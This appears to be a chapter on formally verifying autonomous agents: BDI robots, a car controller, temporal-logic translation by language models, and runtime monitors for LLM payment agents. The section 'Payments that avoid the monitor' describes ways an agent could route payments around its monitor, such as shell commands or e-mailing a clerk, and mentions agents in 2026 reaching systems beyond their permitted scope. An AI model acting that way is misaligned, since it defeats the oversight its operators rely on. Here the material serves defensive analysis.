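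The team ran the program in AJPF, the model checker for BDI programs, with a simulated sensor that reported a person at random. They proved that the robot believes it visits every square unless it sees somebody:

> (□¬B human) → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

To conclude that the robot finds the person, they add three assumptions:

- Correct sensors: at every moment, the robot believes it sees the person if and only if both are in the same square.
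- Correct movement: at every moment, the robot believes it is in a given square if and only if it is there.
- A stationary person: the person stays in one square throughout.

The conclusion then follows in five steps:

1. Suppose the robot never believes that it sees the person.
2. By the AJPF result, it eventually believes that it is in each of the nine squares, including the person's.
3. Because its movement is correct, it really is in the person's square at that moment. The person is there too, because the person never moves.
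4. Because its sensors are correct, it now believes that it sees the person, which contradicts step 1.
5. So at some moment the robot does believe that it sees the person, and because its sensors are correct, the two are then in the same square.

An automatic theorem prover confirmed the result for the nine-square grid.

If any one of these assumptions is false, the robot can fail to find the person. If dust blocks the sensor in the person's square, the robot marks the square as empty and never returns. If the wheels slip, the robot may believe it has reached (1,2) and mark that square as empty while it is still at (1,1). If the person crawls from (2,2) to (0,0) after the robot has checked (0,0), the robot finds (2,2) empty. The AJPF result is still true in all three runs, because the robot believes it has visited all nine squares.

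The movement error is easy to make in this program because the plan adds the belief at(1,2) just before it issues the command to go there. The belief therefore records the robot's intended position rather than a position measured by a sensor. This makes the movement assumption false for an instant on every move, so the proof works only if the belief update and the move count as a single step.

A second robot lifts the rubble, and in one version of its program it keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. The sensors might never report this, so AJPF cannot prove that the robot ever believes the person is free. AJPF can prove only that the robot eventually either intends to free the person or believes the person is free. The stronger result needs the further assumption that this intention always leads the robot to believe that the rubble is clear.

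Reactive robots depend on their sensors in the same way, but with a safety margin the guarantee does not have to assume perfect readings. The robot that went back to its charger at 20 per cent arrived with more than 5 per cent of its battery left, so it would still arrive with some charge if its gauge read up to 5 percentage points too high. With a larger error it might stop on the way.

Any guarantee about a monitored language-model agent depends on the record that the monitor reads. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes that an approval should name the exact payee and amount, a trusted contact should predate the current session, and a new payee should need explicit confirmation. If an approval names only invoice 17, it remains on record even if a fraudster later changes the bank account on the invoice. The researchers could not test these conditions because the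 benchmarks they studied do not record the necessary details.

### A car that accelerates only when it believes it is safe

For a moving vehicle, the facts include speeds and braking distances, which AJPF cannot handle. Dennis and colleagues therefore combined an AJPF check with an existing proof by Loos and colleagues about cars on a motorway. That proof used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix program steps with continuous motion. It showed that a car never hits the one in front if its controller always does one of three things:

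- brake at a rate of at least b;
- choose any acceleration up to A, provided that the gap is safe;
- stay still, if the car has already stopped.

A gap is safe if the car could accelerate for its full reaction time ε, then brake at rate b, and still stop behind a leader that brakes at the maximum rate B. If v is the speed of the car and w the speed of the leader, the ordinary equations of motion give

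> gap > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) − w²/2B

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and the following car has a reaction time of one second. During that second it could accelerate at A = 2 m/s², covering 31 m and reaching 32 m/s. It could then travel another 128 m while braking at b = 4 m/s². The leader could stop in 56.25 m by braking at B = 8 m/s², so the gap must be more than 102.75 m.

Dennis and colleagues wrote a BDI agent that tries to drive at the speed limit and also responds to the driver's pedals. AJPF tried every combination of its four percepts, even those in which the driver accelerates and brakes at once, and proved

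> □(A accelerate → B safe)

If the agent believes "safe" only when the gap is safe, the motion proof covers every acceleration the agent chooses. Similar properties have been proved for an agent that changes lanes. This approach doesn't require KeYmaera to model the agent's goals or AJPF to solve equations of motion.

The two proofs do not fit together completely. The motion proof also requires the car to brake when the gap stops being safe, but the AJPF formula covers only acceleration. A car that drove at constant speed into the vehicle ahead would satisfy the formula. The agent has a plan for braking, but someone would still have to prove that it always uses this plan within the reaction time. AJPF cannot prove the timing because its formulas cannot express a limit in seconds.

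Dennis and colleagues also state that they assume the value of "safe" is correct. The condition they print is missing the term εv. For the two cars above, this would reduce the required gap to 57.75 m, which is 45 m too short. This may be only a typo, but an agent that received its "safe" percept from the faulty formula would still pass the AJPF check, because AJPF treats "safe" as a given true-or-false value.

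### Checking an assumption while the agent runs

An agent can test some of these assumptions while running. Stringer and colleagues propose storing a description of the conditions each action needs and the effects it should have. A Mars rover driving between waypoints would compare the result with the description. If it has not arrived, or has used too much time or energy, it treats the action as failed. One failure may be chance, so the action first becomes "suspect", and only repeated failures make it "deprecated". A planner then looks for a replacement, and AJPF can check the repaired plan before the rover uses it. They set this out as a research programme and had not yet built it.

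The rescue robot could detect slipping wheels this way if it had a position sensor to check its belief against, but it could not detect a person moving about behind it. The car could compare its measured deceleration with b and keep a longer gap on an icy road. These checks also rely on sensors, so they still assume that some sensor readings are correct. Stringer and colleagues assume that every report the system receives is correct. Two independent sensors would weaken that assumption, since an error in one would make them disagree.

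Like any monitor, such a check can detect only failures that show in a finite record, such as brakes weaker than b. It also detects them only after the assumption has failed, so the agent needs a fallback that is safe even when the assumption is false. For systems such as drones, where learning from a failure is dangerous, Stringer and colleagues suggest a controlled stop. An invoice agent could stop paying and call the manager. A car that first detects the ice while braking hard may have no safe fallback left.

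### Does the formula mean what its author meant?

Even specialists can misplace a bracket. When Dennis and colleagues write out the rescue robot's search property for all nine squares, they print it as

> □(¬B human → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2)))

Here the □ covers the whole implication, so the formula requires the robot to visit all nine squares even if it finds the person in the second one. The team presumably checked the right version, because AJPF would have rejected this one. People usually notice when a formula is too strong, because a correct program fails it, but they can miss one that is too weak, because a faulty program passes it.

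Few people can write temporal logic, and language models may not translate requirements into it reliably. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), the source of the two figures for correct translations that Dantas and colleagues cite, tested whether models could turn descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a language that specifies the objects, starting state and goal of a planning problem. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1 per cent had valid syntax and 94.4 per cent described a solvable problem, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model, did best, with 34.2 per cent correct after extra training on such tasks.

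These figures measure more than misunderstanding. The models often added object types that the task did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored that mistake. Both models also date from 2024.

Newer models have not removed the difficulty. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) checked each translation with a parser, a planner and a separate prompt to the model that wrote it, and let the model try to repair it up to twice. Translations that passed all these checks could still differ from the reference answers. This also happened with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, especially on tasks involving time and numbers. For many tasks, Rosa and colleagues could compare only the structure of the two versions, so some mismatches may be correct translations in a different form.

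The results for temporal logic look better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, then judged the 450 formulas by hand. Accuracy ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. About a quarter of all the formulas were wrong, and 15 requirements is a small sample.

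Some short requirements were hard to translate. One document allowed a manual override except under two named conditions, and only 17 per cent of the translations of this rule were correct. Many of the formulas allowed the override when neither condition held but did not cover what happens when one does. Another requirement stated that only the person who started a call may talk, while the others may only listen. The models often translated only half of it, and 27 per cent of their attempts succeeded.

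An invoice agent could have the same kind of rule: it may pay an invoice except while the invoice is in dispute. If payable(x) means that the agent may pay x, the correct formula is

> □(disputed(x) → ¬payable(x))

The table lists three faulty versions, and for each one a test that would find the fault.

| Faulty formula | What is wrong | A test that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| □(disputed(x) → (payable(x) ∨ ¬payable(x))) | Every possible trace satisfies it | Ask a logic tool whether the formula is always true |
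| □(contested(x) → ¬payable(x)) | The company's software never sets contested(x) | Check that some run makes the "if" part true |
| □(¬disputed(x) → payable(x)) | It permits payment during a dispute | Apply it to an example trace with a disputed, payable invoice |

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) built the first of these tests into a translation system, which rejects formulas that are always true or always false and tries to repair them. In the experiments, 86 per cent of the system's formulas passed, but only 28 per cent of all its formulas meant the same as the reference, so about two-thirds of those that passed had a different meaning. The developers of RAVON, the off-road robot, used the second test on its stopping rules. Neither test catches the third formula, because it isn't empty or contradictory and it applies to most invoices. A monitor that enforced it would never stop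 a payment on a disputed invoice, and the mistake would not show up in ordinary work.

The remaining check is review by a person. Newcomb and Ochoa advise particular care with every "if … then" and recommend a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. They also had the models generate English explanations of their formulas, which helped the reviewers, although an explanation may describe the intended formula instead of the one written. Asking for five translations raised the chance of at least one correct version to between 87 and 93 per cent, but a person still has to identify which one is correct.

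Software could make the choice easier. Quansah and Bonnah use a program called Spot to decide if two formulas are equivalent, by checking whether any trace satisfies one and not the other. A company could have two people, or a person and a model, translate a rule separately, and show the manager a trace on which the results differ. She can then decide, without reading any logic, whether the agent may pay a disputed invoice. This method would miss a mistake that both translators made.

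Rules written by hand therefore still need review. The main advantage of writing them by hand is that the author usually knows the business and can notice when a written requirement is unclear, whereas a translator might choose one reading.

### Payments that avoid the monitor

In the last case of the proof about the three-state monitor, any other event leaves the list of payments unchanged. This assumes that every payment passes through the monitor, which security engineers call complete mediation. If the agent can also run commands on a computer that stores the bank password, one of those other events can be a payment, and the induction fails even though the monitor's program contains no error.

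During 2026, language-model agents reached systems outside their permitted scope on several occasions, so the assumption that an agent can't bypass its monitor needs its own evidence. A company can keep the bank password where only the monitor can read it, and ask the bank to refuse orders from any machine except the monitor's. It can then test that every payment attempted from the agent's account fails.

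The monitor may also be unable to interpret a call that passes through it. If the agent has a general tool for running commands, the monitor receives the command as text and would have to determine whether running it sends money. The agent could also e-mail a clerk, "Please pay invoice 17 today." The monitor records an ordinary e-mail, and the clerk makes the payment. The precedence rule covers this case only if the clerk's payments need the same approval.

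BDI and reactive agents have fewer tools, but their proofs depend on the same condition. A BDI interpreter runs only actions that occur in a plan, but an action called ask_manager could contain code that also pays small invoices. RAVON's verified program controls the robot's speed only if no other module can send commands to the motors.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes monitors that read only the record of messages, tool calls and tool results, so they cannot check an action missing from that record. Comparing the record with the bank's statement each evening would reveal a payment that had bypassed the monitor, but too late to prevent it.

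### The software that has to be trusted

AJPF checks the BDI program itself, but the agent's interpreter runs on Java PathFinder during the check and on an ordinary Java virtual machine when the agent is in use. The engineer therefore has to trust AJPF, Java PathFinder and the ordinary virtual machine.

The random percepts in the check also have to include everything the real sensor code can deliver. In the examples by Dennis and colleagues, people worked out the possible percepts by hand. The team would like to automate this step so that nobody overlooks a percept. If the car's software could send one that people had missed, such as a warning about ice, no run in the check would include it.

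In the car's plan, "brake" is a request that the interpreter passes to another component, which starts the code that controls the car. The proof covers nothing after the request, so it would still hold if that code had a fault.

RAVON runs a C version of its verified program, so its guarantee also depends on the tool that exported the program and on the C compiler. Running a behaviour tree in the translated form that was verified avoids one such dependency, but the program that executes the tree must still be correct.

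A monitor's safety proof holds for any language model, but it depends on how the tools behave. If the bank updates its payment tool to retry automatically after a timeout, the tool may pay twice when the monitor has allowed only one call.

The monitor's own code can contain mistakes too. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* sorted tools into approvals, payments and other classes by searching their names for pieces of text. One was "ack", which also occurs in "Slack", the name of a messaging service, so the code classified unrelated Slack tools as approvals. It also classified some read-only tools as approvals or financial actions. Correcting both errors raised the share of successful attacks that the monitor flagged from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent and lowered the false-alarm rate from 31.7 to 29.3 per cent.

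The researchers then compared the corrected program with a person's labels for 54 tool names, and it matched 47 exactly. When they tried four ways of classifying the tools, the detection rate on the same attacks ranged from 69.0 to 79.9 per cent, and the false-alarm rate from 26.0 to 43.9 per cent. The formulas stayed the same throughout, so changing the mapping from tool names to logical facts alone affected the results considerably.

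On the STAC attacks, three monitoring programs flagged the same 347 of 483 cases. One was unmodified MonPoly, and another was VeriMon, whose core has a machine-checked proof of correctness. This agreement is good evidence that the monitors evaluate the formulas correctly, but not that the tools are classified correctly, because a wrong label in the shared input would cause the same error in all three.

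Even a correct monitor can fail if the system around it mishandles its state. The three-state monitor blocks a second payment because it records that the first was sent. Suppose its server restarts, and it rebuilds its table from the manager's approvals alone. Invoice 17 then goes back from Sent to Approved, and the monitor allows another payment. Precedence still holds, since the manager did approve the invoice, but the company pays the supplier twice.
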